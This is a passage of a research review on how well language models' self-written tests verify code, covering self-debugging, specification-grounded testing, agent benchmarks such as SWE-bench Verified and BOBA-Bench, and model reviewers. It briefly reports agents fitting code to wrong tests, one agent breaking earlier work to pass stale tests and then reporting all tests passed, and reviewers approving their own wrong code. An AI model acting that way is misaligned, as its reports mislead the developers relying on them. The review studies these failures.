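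On the short problems in HumanEval+ and MBPP+, two rounds of revision helped all four models when they used the benchmarks' tests, but revising with self-written tests mostly made results worse. With detailed feedback, Claude 3.5 Sonnet's success rate on HumanEval+ rose from 89.0% to 94.5% using the benchmark's tests but fell to 79.3% using tests it wrote itself. GPT-4o's rate fell from 87.8% to 85.4% with its own tests.

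Many of those tests were wrong. GPT-4o gave the right expected result in 89.8% of its HumanEval tests, but only 59.2% of its ten-test suites had every result right. If the errors were independent, only about 34% of suites would have none, so the errors must cluster on particular problems. This would be expected if the model misunderstands some problems completely, although some answers may just be hard to calculate. Asking for 20 tests per problem lowered the share of error-free suites to 48.2%, and revision then did slightly more damage.

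Each program in the experiment has one of four outcomes, because it can be right or wrong and it can pass or fail. Only a failure leads to a revision. If the failing program is wrong, the revision may repair it, but if the program is right, the best the model can do is recognise that the test is wrong and change nothing. On HumanEval and MBPP, most failing programs were right. On LiveCodeBench, which collects recent competition problems, most failing programs were wrong. (One sentence in the paper states the opposite about LiveCodeBench, but the explanation that follows it only makes sense if the sentence has the two outcomes swapped.)

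A difference in the share of correct programs can produce this shift even if the tests are equally good on both benchmarks. Suppose a test suite fails 40% of correct programs and 80% of incorrect ones. If 90 of 100 programs are correct, 36 of the 44 that fail are correct. If only 30 are correct, 12 of the 68 that fail are correct. A model therefore has more to gain from its own tests on problems it often gets wrong, provided it can still write reasonable tests for them.

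The LiveCodeBench results partly fit this. The table gives the percentage of problems solved before revision and after two rounds of it.

| | Easy | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, first program | 89.3 | 33.1 | 6.0 |
| GPT-4o, told only that a test failed | 89.9 | 40.0 | 6.9 |
| GPT-4o, shown the failing test | 87.4 | 38.3 | 8.6 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, first program | 93.1 | 48.0 | 16.4 |
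| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, told only that a test failed | 91.2 | 49.7 | 16.4 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, shown the failing test | 85.5 | 43.3 | 8.6 |

GPT-4o improved most on medium problems. Claude scored lower at every difficulty level when given the failing tests, probably because it relied too much on their expected results.

GPT-4o broke a correct program while solving `can_arrange`, a HumanEval problem that asks for the largest index whose element is smaller than the one before it. One of the tests it had written expected 1 where the correct answer was 4, and GPT-4o reinterpreted the problem to fit that test. A failed test shows only that the program and the test disagree, so the model has to work out which one is wrong.

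Chen and colleagues also tried hiding the expected results from the model. They showed it how the program's variables changed on each test input, but not whether the program had passed. This avoids relying on the expected results, which are the least reliable part of the tests, while still using the inputs, 97.6% of which were valid for GPT-4o on HumanEval. GPT-4o improved from 76.5% to 79.1% on MBPP+ and from 46.0% to 47.6% on LiveCodeBench, while Llama lost 1.6 points on MBPP+. These differences are small (1.2 points on HumanEval is two problems), so the approach looks safer than repairing code to fit doubtful tests, but not clearly useful.

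### Tests written after faulty code

In Sion and April's study, a model in a fresh context wrote better tests than the model that had just built the program, but the builder had understood the task correctly. Two other experiments looked at what happens when the program is wrong.

Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring the Influence of Incorrect Code on Test Generation*, asked 11 models to write tests for 470 problems from HumanEval, MBPP and APPS, a set of harder exercises. Given the task description and a correct program, the models wrote tests with the correct expected result 73.9% of the time. This fell to 47.1% when the program was incorrect. The rate was about 72% with the description alone, so adding a correct program hardly helped, but adding an incorrect one made the tests much less accurate. Tests written from the description alone also caught 69% of the faulty programs,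 compared with 63% when the model could see the faulty program.

The models seemed less easily misled by their own wrong code than by wrong code from elsewhere. Swapping a right program for a wrong one lowered test accuracy by 8.5 points on average when the model had written both, and by 17.1 points when the code came from elsewhere. But the results varied so much between models that the 8.5-point average is hard to trust. On HumanEval, CodeLlama's tests were 42 points more accurate with its own wrong programs than with its own right ones.

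In *On the risk of coding before testing*, Konstantinou, Tambon and Papadakis (2026) reproduced the way people use coding assistants by asking each model for a program and then for tests in the same conversation. They used Llama 3.3 70B, Claude Haiku 4.5, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, GPT-4.1-mini and GPT-5-mini. The problems came from HumanEval+, MBPP and BigCodeBench, the last of which requires external software libraries.

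Each model first wrote ten solutions per problem. The researchers kept those that ran without crashing but gave a wrong output and failed no more than half of the reference tests. For each problem, they chose the remaining solution that failed the fewest tests. They then put this faulty program into a conversation as the model's own answer and asked the model to test it. For comparison, the same model wrote tests in a new conversation that contained only the task description, as it would when writing tests before any code.

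A fault counted as detected if at least one test failed on the faulty program and passed on the reference solution. Tests written from the description alone detected 25% of faults, compared with about 14% for tests written after the faulty code. They did better for all five models, by between 7.9 points (Llama) and 17.7 points (GPT-4.1-mini).

The tests' expected results are a more likely cause of the gap than the number of tests or how much code they ran. Claude Haiku 4.5 wrote 7,789 tests when it could see the code and was asked to check its tests with a series of questions, compared with 4,374 from the description alone, but the larger set detected fewer faults. Both sets ran nearly all lines of the code. Tests written with the code visible often triggered the bug more frequently than tests from the description alone, yet they detected fewer faults and more often treated the buggy output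 as correct. Prompts that asked the model to reason step by step or summarise the code first did not remove the problem.

The percentages depend heavily on the filter, which selected faults that few reference tests catch. A model would probably detect a larger share of its ordinary mistakes. On these difficult faults, even the better approach, writing tests from the description, missed three quarters. If every correct program passed the tests, a pass would multiply the odds that a program is correct by only about 1.33 with tests from the description and 1.16 with tests written after the code. The experiment kept only wrong programs, so it didn't measure how many correct programs either set of tests would reject.

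An agent can get some of this benefit with little extra work by writing its tests in a fresh session. But if it rewrites those tests after seeing the code fail them, it could reintroduce the same bias.

### Giving the tester a specification

A fresh session helps little when the task description omits the behaviour that matters. Haeri and Ghelichi (2026), in *Specification Grounding Drives Test Effectiveness for LLM Code*, studied this case with small Python tasks. One task was `clamp(x, lo, hi)`, which forces a number into a range. The full specification requires an error when the lower limit exceeds the upper one, but the short request given to the programming model doesn't mention this.

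In the main experiment, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote 48 programs for eight such tasks, and 30 of the programs were buggy. Claude Sonnet 4.6 then wrote the tests without seeing the programs, and the experiment varied only its instructions.

| What the tester received | Buggy programs caught, of 30 |
|---|---|
| The request alone | 0 |
| The request, with twice as many tests | 3 |
| The request, with an instruction to list the required behaviours before writing tests | 2 |
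| The request, with an instruction to test invalid inputs and edge cases | 18 |
| The request, with an instruction to check general properties on many random inputs | 28 |
| The full specification as a paragraph | 27 |
| The full specification as separate rules, with one test for each | 30 |

The content of the specification mattered much more than its format, and it also helped the model repair bugs. The tester told to cover edge cases caught 18 bugs, but the model fully repaired only 11. With one test per rule, the model repaired all 30 bugs. In a later task, the specification required a duration of exactly one hour to appear as "1h". A tester without this rule wrote a test that required "1h 0m 0s", and the model changed its program to match.

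Haeri and Ghelichi repeated the experiment with either OpenAI's GPT-5.3-codex or Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash in every role. Giving the tester the rules, rather than telling it to cover edge cases, raised the share of programs that ended up correct by 28 percentage points with GPT-5.3-codex and 19 with Gemini 3.5 Flash. In a separate set of six tasks, the edge cases came from published standards, such as the checksum in a book's ISBN. On those tasks, the tester with the rules caught every bug, while the tester told to cover edge cases caught 32%.

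One objection to all these comparisons is that the tester with the specification had requirements that neither the programmer nor the other testers had seen, so its better results are unsurprising. By the standard OpenAI used in its audit of SWE-bench Verified, many of the official tests here would be wide, because they check behaviour that isn't in the request. Haeri and Ghelichi reply that they wanted to measure the size of the effect against a tester that already looked for edge cases. That is a fair answer, but an agent with only the short request still lacks those requirements. A model that derived rules from the request by itself recovered only part of the benefit, because it mostly restated the request.

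Their evidence on false rejects has a similar problem. On three harder tasks, tests written from the rules never rejected correct code, while tests from the tester told to cover edge cases did so in 33% of checks. All of those rejections came from giving the input 0 to `excel_column`, a function that turns a positive whole number into the letters of a spreadsheet column. Each set of edge-case tests required an error for 0, but the reference solution returns an empty string. Since the specification covers only positive numbers, either result seems defensible. The tests based on Python's standard library are more convincing, because Haeri and Ghelichi didn't write the reference code. There, the tester without the rules rejected correct code in 68% of checks, and the tester with them never did.

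They also deliberately damaged the specifications. When they removed the rules about invalid inputs, the tests caught only 6 of the 30 bugs but rejected no correct code. When they added a false rule instead, the tests still caught all 30 bugs, but 15 of 87 had the wrong expected result. An agent with an incomplete specification would therefore miss bugs without warning, because all its tests would still be valid.

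### Test suites for whole applications

A function with five rules needs about five tests, but a whole application may need hundreds. *TestSuiteBench* (Egashira, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues, 2026) examines whether agents can write that many when given only a detailed specification. The benchmark contains 165 open-source applications, with a median of 679 reference tests and a specification of about 5,600 words.

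The researchers also made an average of 74 faulty versions of each application, called mutants. Each one violates a single requirement, and 73% of the mutants fail exactly one reference test. A test is valid if the original application passes it, and a suite's mutation score is the share of mutants that its valid tests catch. The reference suite catches every mutant, so a score of 100% is possible.

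Each agent also built the applications from the same specifications, so its programming and testing abilities can be compared. All figures in the table are percentages.

| Agent's model | Mutants caught | Valid tests | Reference tests passed by its own programs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 55.5 | 96.1 | 91.8 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 50.1 | 94.3 | 92.7 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 37.9 | 88.2 | 86.2 |
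| GPT-5.6 Sol | 37.7 | 94.4 | 86.9 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 28.6 | 78.1 | 66.8 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 19.3 | 74.1 | 65.4 |

The agents' tests fell short mainly because they covered too little of the behaviour, not because they expected wrong results. The scores stayed about the same when the agents could also run the original application, which would have let them look up the correct output for any input. In one application, the `run` command had to accept several files, and a mutant ignored every file after the first. GPT-5.6 Sol tested the command with one file and missed the fault, while Claude Opus 5 used two and caught it. Sol's suites were about 80% smaller than the reference suites on average.

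Raising Sol's reasoning effort from low to its highest tested level increased its mutation score from 31.3% to 46.5% and its cost from $0.45 to $2.40 per application. Claude Opus 5 scored 55.5% at a cost of $10.56.

At a mutation score of 55.5%, the tests miss 44.5% of the mutants, but an agent could miss a larger or smaller share of its own bugs. The mutants are narrow by design, while a serious bug in a real program may break many behaviours at once, which makes it easier to catch. However, an agent's own bugs can also come from its misunderstandings, which are harder for it to detect than mutants. The benchmark doesn't measure either effect.

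Even at the best agent's 96.1% validity, a suite of 600 tests would contain about 23 that a correct application would fail, so an agent couldn't sensibly insist that its code pass them all.

Comparing this result with Haeri and Ghelichi's suggests that a good specification mainly helps the agent get the expected results right. Someone still has to make sure that every requirement gets a test. Writing one test per rule did this for tasks with about five rules, but a test can still miss a bug if the tester chooses the wrong input. In one of Haeri and Ghelichi's additional tasks, a rule required an error for any chunk size below 1. The tester tried 0, which already caused an error, and missed the bug that appeared at −1.

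### Training a model to write tests

A model can also learn to write better tests through reinforcement learning, in which it produces many answers and training makes the rewarded ones more likely. The reward is difficult to choose. If any valid test is rewarded, the model can write trivial tests that catch nothing. If only tests that expose a fault are rewarded, a weak model almost never succeeds and so has little to learn from.

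Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Two-Stage Reinforcement Learning for Sound and Adversarial Test Generation in Code LLMs*, therefore changed the reward during training. In the first stage, a test earned a reward of 1 if the reference solution passed it and it wasn't copied from the problem's examples. The second stage began once about 75% of the tests were right. A test then earned 1 only if it also made a particular wrong program fail. The model had recently written that program, so the targets changed as its mistakes changed. The same model also learned to write better solutions, using tests from the dataset.

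The tester sees the program it is testing, which did harm in Konstantinou and colleagues' experiment. Here the second-stage reward counters the resulting bias, because a test that treats the program's wrong output as correct earns no reward.

After training, the model writes several programs and one test for each, then uses MaxPass to pick the program that passes the most tests. Xu and colleagues give a bound on how often this goes wrong. Let u be the share of tests with a wrong expected result, and d the share that are right and expose a given wrong program, taking the wrong program that is hardest to expose. If at least one of N programs is right, the tests are independent and d is greater than u, then with K tests

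P(choosing a wrong program) ≤ (N − 1) · exp(−K(d − u)²/2)

The first training stage aims to lower u and the second to raise d. The bound is weak when there are few tests. With 16 programs, 16 tests and a difference of 0.2 between d and u, the bound is about 11, which is useless because a probability cannot exceed 1. Getting it below 5% would take about 290 tests. If the model misreads the problem, u may exceed d, and then more tests offer no guarantee.

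The experiments used small DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen models and 6,318 training problems from the TACO collection. The table gives the percentage of problems that the 7-billion-parameter model solved with one attempt, and with a choice among 16 programs on TACO or 32 on LiveCodeBench. The reward model is a separate model that scores answers without running any tests.

| | One attempt | Chosen by self-written tests | Chosen by a reward model |
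|---|---|---|---|
| TACO, before training | 14.4 | 18.7 | 24.9 |
| TACO, after training | 24.1 | 35.4 | 31.1 |
| LiveCodeBench, before training | 28.6 | 43.0 | 42.7 |
| LiveCodeBench, after training | 37.0 | 48.8 | 43.0 |

On TACO, choosing programs by self-written tests added 4.3 points before training and 11.3 afterwards. On LiveCodeBench, the gain shrank from 14.4 points to 11.8, so the higher final score there comes more from better programs than from better selection. The tests still improved relative to the reward model on both benchmarks. Selection by self-written tests also scored higher after this training than after ordinary training on a fixed set of examples, when it scored 27.3% on TACO and 44.7% on LiveCodeBench.

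This training needs a reference solution for every problem, but the trained model can write tests without one. A model trained on competition problems could therefore write tests for work that has no official score, although these experiments measured it only on more competition problems.

### What short functions leave out

Strong models now solve so many short problems that researchers have trouble finding wrong programs to study. Huang and colleagues had to drop 79 of HumanEval's 164 problems for lack of wrong solutions. Haeri and Ghelichi found no bugs in 45 programs for tasks whose difficulty lay in the algorithm, and their specification rules did not help on HumanEval+. The remaining evidence comes from weaker models, faults selected for being hard to detect, or requests with missing rules. It shows how self-written tests fail but can't be used to estimate how often they fail in ordinary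 work.

Huang and colleagues also tried larger programs, using 493 bugs from the BugsInPy collection and 500 tasks from SWE-bench. The models wrote no correct tests for most of them, whether they saw the faulty code or the repaired version, which left only 41 tasks for the comparison. The models detected 13.5% of those bugs when they saw the repaired code and 7.1% when they saw the faulty code. The models dated from 2024 or earlier, and keeping only tasks where at least some tests worked makes testing look easier than it was.

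The experiments also settle in advance decisions that an agent in a real repository makes for itself, such as whether to write a test, what to read first, and whether to delete a test that fails. Every test in the experiments compares a program's behaviour with a known correct result, but a request to make a settings page less confusing comes with no such result. The agent can test that the page loads and the buttons work, but the page could pass both tests and still be as confusing as before.

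## Experiments on coding agents that rely on their own tests

*Rethinking the Value of Agent-Generated Tests for LLM-Based Software Engineering Agents* (Chen, Peng and colleagues, 2026) examined how agents test their own bug fixes in 5,000 runs on SWE-bench Verified. The agents ran in mini-SWE-agent, a simple program that lets a model run shell commands and read the output. Its standard prompt recommends testing edge cases and leaves the rest to the model.

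### How often agents write tests

Six models each attempted all 500 tasks once with the standard prompt. Chen and colleagues checked whether each run created at least one new Python file whose name marks it as a test. The last two columns of the table, calculated from their counts, split each model's runs by whether they created such a file. All figures are percentages.

| Model | Runs with a new test file | Tasks solved | Solved with a test file | Solved without one |
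|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 83.6 | 74.4 | 75.6 | 68.3 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 62.0 | 74.2 | 76.1 | 71.1 |
| GPT-5.2 | 2.4 | 71.8 | 75.0 | 71.7 |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | 97.6 | 63.4 | 63.3 | 66.7 |
| MiniMax M2 | 98.6 | 61.0 | 61.3 | 42.9 |
| DeepSeek v3.2 Reasoner | 88.4 | 60.0 | 62.7 | 39.7 |

GPT-5.2 almost never wrote a test file but solved more tasks than Kimi K2 Thinking, which almost always wrote one. This is weak evidence about the value of tests, because GPT-5.2 may simply be better at fixing bugs. Comparing runs by the same model is fairer but can still mislead. DeepSeek solved 63% of tasks when it wrote a test file and 40% when it didn't, but the second figure comes from just 58 tasks. When DeepSeek attempted those 58 again later in the study, it solved 33 (57%), even though it wrote test files for only four. The missing tests therefore can't explain most of the gap, and something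 else probably went wrong in the first runs.

The amount of testing is also a poor sign of success. In runs that created test files, agents ran those files an average of 6.45 times when they failed the task and 4.82 times when they solved it, presumably because they keep testing when a bug is hard. These commands ended with an error about equally often in both groups (21% and 20%). A larger number of tests is not necessarily better either. In *SWE Atlas* (2026), a benchmark that grades test writing as a separate task, stronger models wrote fewer and more precise tests.

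### Printed values and assertions

An assertion stops the program if a value differs from the expected result, while a print statement only displays the value. In the test files of the five models other than GPT-5.2, Chen and colleagues counted 8,796 assertions and 44,196 print statements that displayed a runtime value, or about five prints for every assertion. Most of the prints showed concrete values, such as the result of a function. Between 52% and 60% of each model's assertions required one exact value.

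Many of these files are therefore a different kind of proxy from the test suites in the experiments on short functions. A file that contains only prints finishes without an error even when the printed values are wrong, so it never passes or fails in a meaningful sense. An agent working on the SymPy bug could print `nthroot_mod(17*17, 5, 17)` and look for 0 in the output. The model then judges the result by reading the output, so nobody can measure a false accept rate from the test file alone.

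Printing values can help an agent find the cause of a bug. It also avoids a problem seen in the self-debugging experiments by Chen, Tao and colleagues, in which wrong expected results led to changes that broke working code. But an agent that never commits to an expected result can easily accept whatever value appears. The counts cover only what the files contain, not what the agents concluded from them, so they don't show how often this happens.

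### Asking for more tests, or for none

Next, Chen and colleagues changed the prompt for four of the models and ran all 500 tasks again. They told GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro to write at least one new test file, and told Kimi and DeepSeek to write none. The arrows show the change from the standard prompt to the new one.

| Model | Runs with a new test file | Tasks solved | 95% interval for the change in tasks solved |
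|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 12 → 478 | 359 → 359 | −14 to +14 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 310 → 489 | 371 → 366 | −17 to +7 |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | 488 → 151 | 317 → 304 | −32 to +6 |
| DeepSeek v3.2 Reasoner | 442 → 73 | 300 → 291 | −29 to +11 |

The totals moved by 0 to 13 tasks, and none of the changes is statistically significant. The experiment doesn't support the conclusion that self-written tests make no difference.

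The prompts controlled only the writing of new test files. Agents in every condition could still run the repository's existing tests or check a value with a one-line command, and the counts include neither. GPT-5.2 may have tested its work this way all along. Kimi also ignored the instruction in 151 runs, which would make any measured effect smaller.

The intervals also include real losses. Kimi's result is compatible with losing 32 of 500 tasks, which most users would care about. Together, Kimi and DeepSeek lost 113 tasks they had solved before and gained 91. If we treat these changes as independent, chance alone would produce a gap at least this large about one time in seven, so the results are weak evidence of harm and even weaker evidence that nothing changed.

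An unchanged total can also hide changes on individual tasks. GPT-5.2 solved 27 tasks it had previously failed and failed 27 it had previously solved. The new tests might have helped with some bugs and misled the agent on others, or the results might just vary from run to run. A second set of runs with the standard prompt would help separate these explanations, but the study has only one run per task and prompt. Some of the standard runs also used a different version of mini-SWE-agent or a different route to the model. Good fixes sometimes fail the hidden tests, which adds more noise.

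The difference in token use is much clearer. Without the usual test files, Kimi used 49% fewer input tokens (the units of text a model reads) and DeepSeek used 33% fewer. When GPT-5.2 had to write tests, it used 9% more input and 20% more output but solved the same number of tasks. For someone running Kimi on a tight budget, nearly halving the input might be worth solving 13 fewer tasks.

### Changing only the tests

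*ExecCritic* (Tao, Peng and colleagues, 2026) gives a better idea of what the tests contribute, because it kept the repairing model fixed and varied the tests. One agent wrote tests, and another used the results as feedback for its repair. When GPT-5.6 did both jobs, it solved 85.7% of SWE-bench Verified, up from 81.5%. With feedback from the official tests, it solved 89.7%, so the generated tests produced about half of the possible gain.

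The smaller model Qwen-3.5-35B solved 61.2% without this feedback, 57.3% with tests that Qwen wrote and 65.3% with tests from GPT-5.6. An average effect of "writing tests" hides the fact that some tests help the repairing model and others hurt it. This may be one reason why the prompt experiment found so little.

Even tests written by GPT-5.6 added only 0.7 points on SWE-bench Pro, compared with 11.8 for the official tests. Tao and colleagues suggest that generated tests may focus on one behaviour described in the issue and leave other required behaviours unchecked.

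### Twenty requests in a row

Developers usually follow one request to an agent with another. If the agent wrongly accepts its first piece of work, the second builds on the mistake. *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)* (Cuadron and Gupta, 2026) introduces BOBA-Bench, a benchmark for measuring the consequences of these false accepts.

The benchmark draws on the histories of 140 open-source Python projects, using changes in which developers altered both the code and its tests. A language model turned each change into a written request, working from the developers' tests but not their code. Models from three families then compared each request with its hidden tests, and the request was rewritten until all three agreed that it contained enough information. The benchmark has 280 chains of 20 consecutive requests each.

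The agent receives each request in a new conversation, and the repository contains its earlier changes. It edits the code, runs any tests it chooses and submits. A grader then runs the hidden tests for this request and all earlier ones, but the agent never learns the result. The next request arrives even if the work was wrong. Ten models attempted every chain eight times, again through mini-SWE-agent.

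A chain counts as complete if the final repository passes all the hidden tests. On average, the agents completed 51% of chains, ranging from 39% for Claude Opus 4.8 to 67% for Claude Opus 5.5. They got every request right the first time, without breaking an earlier one, in fewer than 40% of attempts.

Cuadron and Gupta contrast the 51% with a 95% success rate on single requests, but that rate depends on the code the agent starts from.

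| Code beneath the request | Range across the ten models | Average |
|---|---|---|
| Developers' own code | 93.2% to 96.5% | 94.5% |
| Agent's own code, after every earlier request has passed its tests | 91.2% to 95.9% | 93.6% |
| Agent's own code during a chain, including any mistakes | 66.2% to 84.0% | 74.1% |

The 95% figure best matches success on the developers' code. The much lower figure for requests during a chain is easy to misread, because a request counts as failed as long as a test from any earlier request still fails. An unrepaired mistake at request 3 can therefore cause every request up to request 20 to be counted as failed, even if the agent does all the later work correctly. New failures appeared at only 8.6% of requests.

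Success can fall from 95% to 51% even if agents work no worse in a chain. If each of 20 requests independently succeeded 95% of the time, all 20 would succeed only 36% of the time. Cuadron and Gupta find that a constant failure rate per request predicts the share of flawless chains to within three percentage points. The observed 51% is higher than 36% partly because it includes chains in which the agent made a mistake and later repaired it.

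A direct comparison gives better evidence that unnoticed mistakes do damage. Three models each attempted the request that followed a mistake twice, starting once from their own faulty repository and once from the developers' code at the same point. Kimi K3 failed 25.0% of these requests on its faulty code and 5.6% on the developers' code. GPT-6 Astra failed 28.5% and 13.5%. Claude Fable 5 failed 21.8% and 13.1%, a difference small enough to be chance. Only 27% of the tests that failed during a chain ever passed again, so the agents seldom repaired their mistakes later.

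### What a passing local run is worth

GPT-5.6 made a mistake in cleo, a library for building command-line programs, that shows how an agent's checks can miss a failure. Request 8 was for three decorators, which are labels a programmer puts above a function to change how the program treats it. A decorator used alone had to register a command, and in GPT-5.6's code it did. Request 9 was to make the decorators work together on one function.

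In the new conversation, GPT-5.6 concluded that it had no earlier behaviour to preserve because the decorators were a recent addition. It rewrote two of them so they no longer registered a command when used alone. Its own checks covered only the combined form, all 41 visible tests for that part of the library passed, and it submitted the work. The hidden test for request 9 also passed, but two hidden tests from request 8 failed from then until the end of the chain.

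This type of mistake is common. In 38.5% of the chains that went wrong, the code at the first failure passed every test for the new request but broke something that had worked before. Even perfect tests of the new behaviour would accept that code.

Cuadron and Gupta also checked what the agents had done before each of 55,487 submissions. The agents had run tests before 97% of them. Of all submissions, 8.6% failed the hidden tests, compared with 8.3% of those that followed a passing local test run. A passing run therefore multiplied the odds that a submission was correct by only about 1.04.

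One reason for this tiny effect is that agents tend to revise their code until the local tests pass, so most of the remaining mistakes are ones the tests can't detect. The 1.04 measures how much the agent should trust the final pass, and a pass can deserve almost no trust even if testing made the code much better.

Cuadron and Gupta conclude that agents trust their own tests too much, but many of those tests were not self-written. In a sample of 600 submissions by five models from an earlier version of the experiment, agents ran the repository's existing tests in more than 80% of cases. They wrote a test file before only 22% of the failed submissions and 10% of the successful ones. The result therefore concerns local testing in general. In at least 14% of the failures in this sample, the agent submitted its work even though its own test output had named a test that later failed in grading.

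BOBA-Bench also makes local tests less useful than they would be in many projects. Developers normally add new tests to the repository, where they catch later changes that break the new behaviour. BOBA-Bench keeps those tests hidden and can leave outdated ones in the repository. In a project called lkml, request 4 asked Claude Fable 5 for a function that formats lists. Two old tests of a different function failed because earlier requests had deliberately changed its output. Fable 5 changed the output back, which broke the work from requests 2 and 3, and reported that all 87 tests passed.

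When Cuadron and Gupta left the tests from earlier requests in the repository, the success rate on the next request rose by 4 to 5 percentage points for both GPT-5.6 and Fable 5. Both had already succeeded about 94% of the time, so this was most of the possible improvement. Some of the gain came from names and conventions that the tests revealed, but the result still suggests that agents would make fewer unnoticed mistakes in a project that keeps its tests up to date.

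### Suites written from the specification

To examine self-written tests separately, Cuadron and Gupta had four models write test suites from the text of a request alone. Each model wrote eight suites for one request from each project. Cuadron and Gupta ran the suites on the developers' code, which is correct, and on incorrect implementations of the same request.

The paper gives the share of suites that reject wrong code, and subtracting that share from 100% gives the pass rate on wrong code. The ratio a/b from Bayes' rule is the pass rate on right code divided by the pass rate on wrong code.

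| Model | Suites that pass right code | Suites that pass wrong code | a/b | Projects with wrong code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 55.9% | 87.0% | 0.64 | 7 |
| GPT-5.6 | 30.1% | 49.2% | 0.61 | 10 |
| Kimi K3 | 35.5% | 31.5% | 1.13 | 8 |
| GLM-5.2 | 42.2% | 16.5% | 2.56 | 20 |

A ratio below 1 would mean that passing the tests makes the code less likely to be right. If the code had an even chance of being right beforehand, passing one of Fable 5's suites would lower that chance to 39%, while passing one of GLM-5.2's would raise it to 72%. It would be strange for a pass to count against the code, and there are good reasons to doubt that these ratios show that it does.

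The pass rate for correct code covers every project, but the rate for wrong code covers only projects where the model itself had written a wrong implementation, which for Fable 5 was 7 of 140. Suppose its test suites passed correct code 95% of the time in those seven projects and 54% of the time in the others. The overall rate for correct code would still be about 56%, but within the seven projects the ratio of the correct-code rate to the wrong-code rate would be 95/87, or 1.09, and a pass would be weak evidence that the code was correct.

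The ratios are probably also lower because of who wrote the code. Human developers wrote the right code, and they may have settled details differently from the model. The wrong code came from projects where the model had misread the request, and the same misreading may have shaped its tests. An agent that tests its own right code would probably get fewer false rejects than the table suggests.

The small number of projects also makes the ratios imprecise. GPT-5.6's suites rejected 50.8% of wrong code, with a 95% interval from 23% to 78%. Even if its pass rate on right code were exact, the ratio could be from about 0.4 to 1.4. Across the corresponding intervals, Fable 5's ratio stays below 1 and GLM-5.2's stays above 1, but those intervals don't account for the mismatch between the two sets of projects. It is also unclear how the pass rates treat the 11% to 24% of suites that didn't run.

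The pass rates on correct code are more reliable because they cover all the projects. The developers' code failed the test suites between 44% and 70% of the time.

### Reviewing finished code

A separate experiment avoids the mismatch by pairing correct and wrong code. For each of the ten models, Cuadron and Gupta took 109 wrong implementations from the chains and paired each with a correct implementation of the same request by the same model. All ten models then reviewed all the implementations, for a total of 21,800 reviews. The reviewers weren't told which model had written the code. They could write and run tests before accepting the code, rejecting it or abstaining.

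The models judged correctly whether code was right 53% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. Seven of the models accepted nearly everything, including 77% to 95% of the wrong code. The three GPT models were stricter, but they rejected 41% to 58% of the right code and still accepted 40% to 55% of the wrong code. Claude Opus 5.5 did best, accepting 92% of the right code and 77% of the wrong code, so its approval multiplies the odds that the code is right by about 1.2. For GPT-6 Astra, the factor is 1.03.

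The reviewers' own tests were no better. Depending on the reviewer, the tests failed the wrong version and passed the right one in only 2% to 13% of pairs. This is more reliable evidence about self-written tests than the earlier ratios, because each reviewer tested more than a thousand pairs.

The wrong implementations were unusually hard to recognise because each had already passed its author's checks. Models would probably do better on a random sample of faulty code. But an agent doing a final review of work it has just tested faces the same difficulty, so this selection makes the experiment fairly realistic for that situation.

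Some of the code marked wrong may also be acceptable. A model that re-ran doubtful cases judged that the hidden tests were stricter than the request, or contradicted it, in 795 of the 4,787 failures in the chains (17%). No human checked these labels. If the same share applies to the reviewed code, even a perfect reviewer would accept about 17% of the implementations marked wrong, which is still far below the 77% to 95% that the lenient models accepted.

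Several models were more lenient with their own code, even though they weren't told it was theirs. Opus 5.5 accepted 91% of its own wrong implementations and 75% of other models'. The GPT models accepted 68% to 82% of their own wrong code, compared with 37% to 52% of other models'. They also rejected their own correct code less often, by a similar margin, so they judged their own code about as accurately as other models' code. One would expect this if a model interprets a request the same way when it writes the code and when it reviews it.

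### One message from outside

To test how much outside help agents need to find these mistakes, Cuadron and Gupta ran every chain again. After each failed request except the last, they told the agent that external verification had failed, without giving a reason. The agent then had one chance to repair the work, in a new conversation, before the next request arrived.

The share of completed chains rose from 51% to 59%. The gain ranged from 1 point for GPT-5.6 to 22 points for GLM-5.3, and for three of the ten models it could be due to chance. The repairs also raised the share of chains in which an agent broke a previously passing test by 3 to 9 points. In a related experiment, three models got a new conversation on the same faulty code but no message, and this didn't help, so the benefit came from telling the models that something was wrong.

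The message came from the hidden tests, so it appeared after every failure and never after a success. The eight-point gain is therefore an estimate of how much a perfect outside check can help when it reports only whether the code passed. A check that also identifies the fault can help more. When given the names of the failing tests, Opus 5.5 repaired 44.5% of its mistakes in one round, compared with 16.8% after the bare message. Repeating the bare message for up to four rounds raised the repair rate to only 28.8%.

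Cuadron and Gupta also tested a less reliable check by sending the same message after some correct submissions. GPT-5.6 and GPT-6 Astra each worked through 100 chains, this time with each chain in one continuous conversation. The table gives the percentage of chains in which every request passed.

| | GPT-5.6 | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| No message | 44 | 49 |
| Message after every failure | 60 | 64 |
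| Message after every failure and 10% of correct submissions | 58 | 64 |
| Message after every failure and 50% of correct submissions | 47 | 53 |

An occasional false alarm did little harm because the code usually still passed after the agents changed it. At a false alarm rate of one in two, most of the gain disappeared. The test suites that models wrote from the specification rejected correct code 44% to 70% of the time. If they rejected an agent's own correct code as often, using them to trigger repairs would help little, even if they caught every mistake. In fact, GPT-5.6's suites missed about half of the incorrect code.

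## Experiments on milestone checks and progress reports

Agents can use test suites to check programs. When an agent changes a customer's phone settings or orders a shirt, there is no program to test, but the agent can still check whether it has reached a milestone.

How far a milestone check can be trusted depends on who sets the milestones and how they are checked. A designer who knows the task can set them, the agent can write its own, or an algorithm can look for states that successful attempts have in common. The check can query the environment, or a model can judge what it sees. A query's result doesn't depend on the agent's own assessment of its work, but it covers only states that someone has made observable. A model can judge any milestone that can be described in a sentence, but it may repeat a mistake the agent made in the work.

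### Multiplying milestone probabilities

Suppose a task has five milestones that must be reached in order, and the agent reaches each one in 80% of the attempts that reached the one before. The chance of completing the whole task is 0.8⁵, or 32.8%.

The same agent scores much higher on other summary measures. If an attempt ends at the first missed milestone, the average attempt reaches 2.7 of the five, or 54%. If the agent can carry on after a miss and each milestone independently succeeds 80% of the time, the average attempt reaches 80% of the milestones, but still only 32.8% of attempts reach all five.

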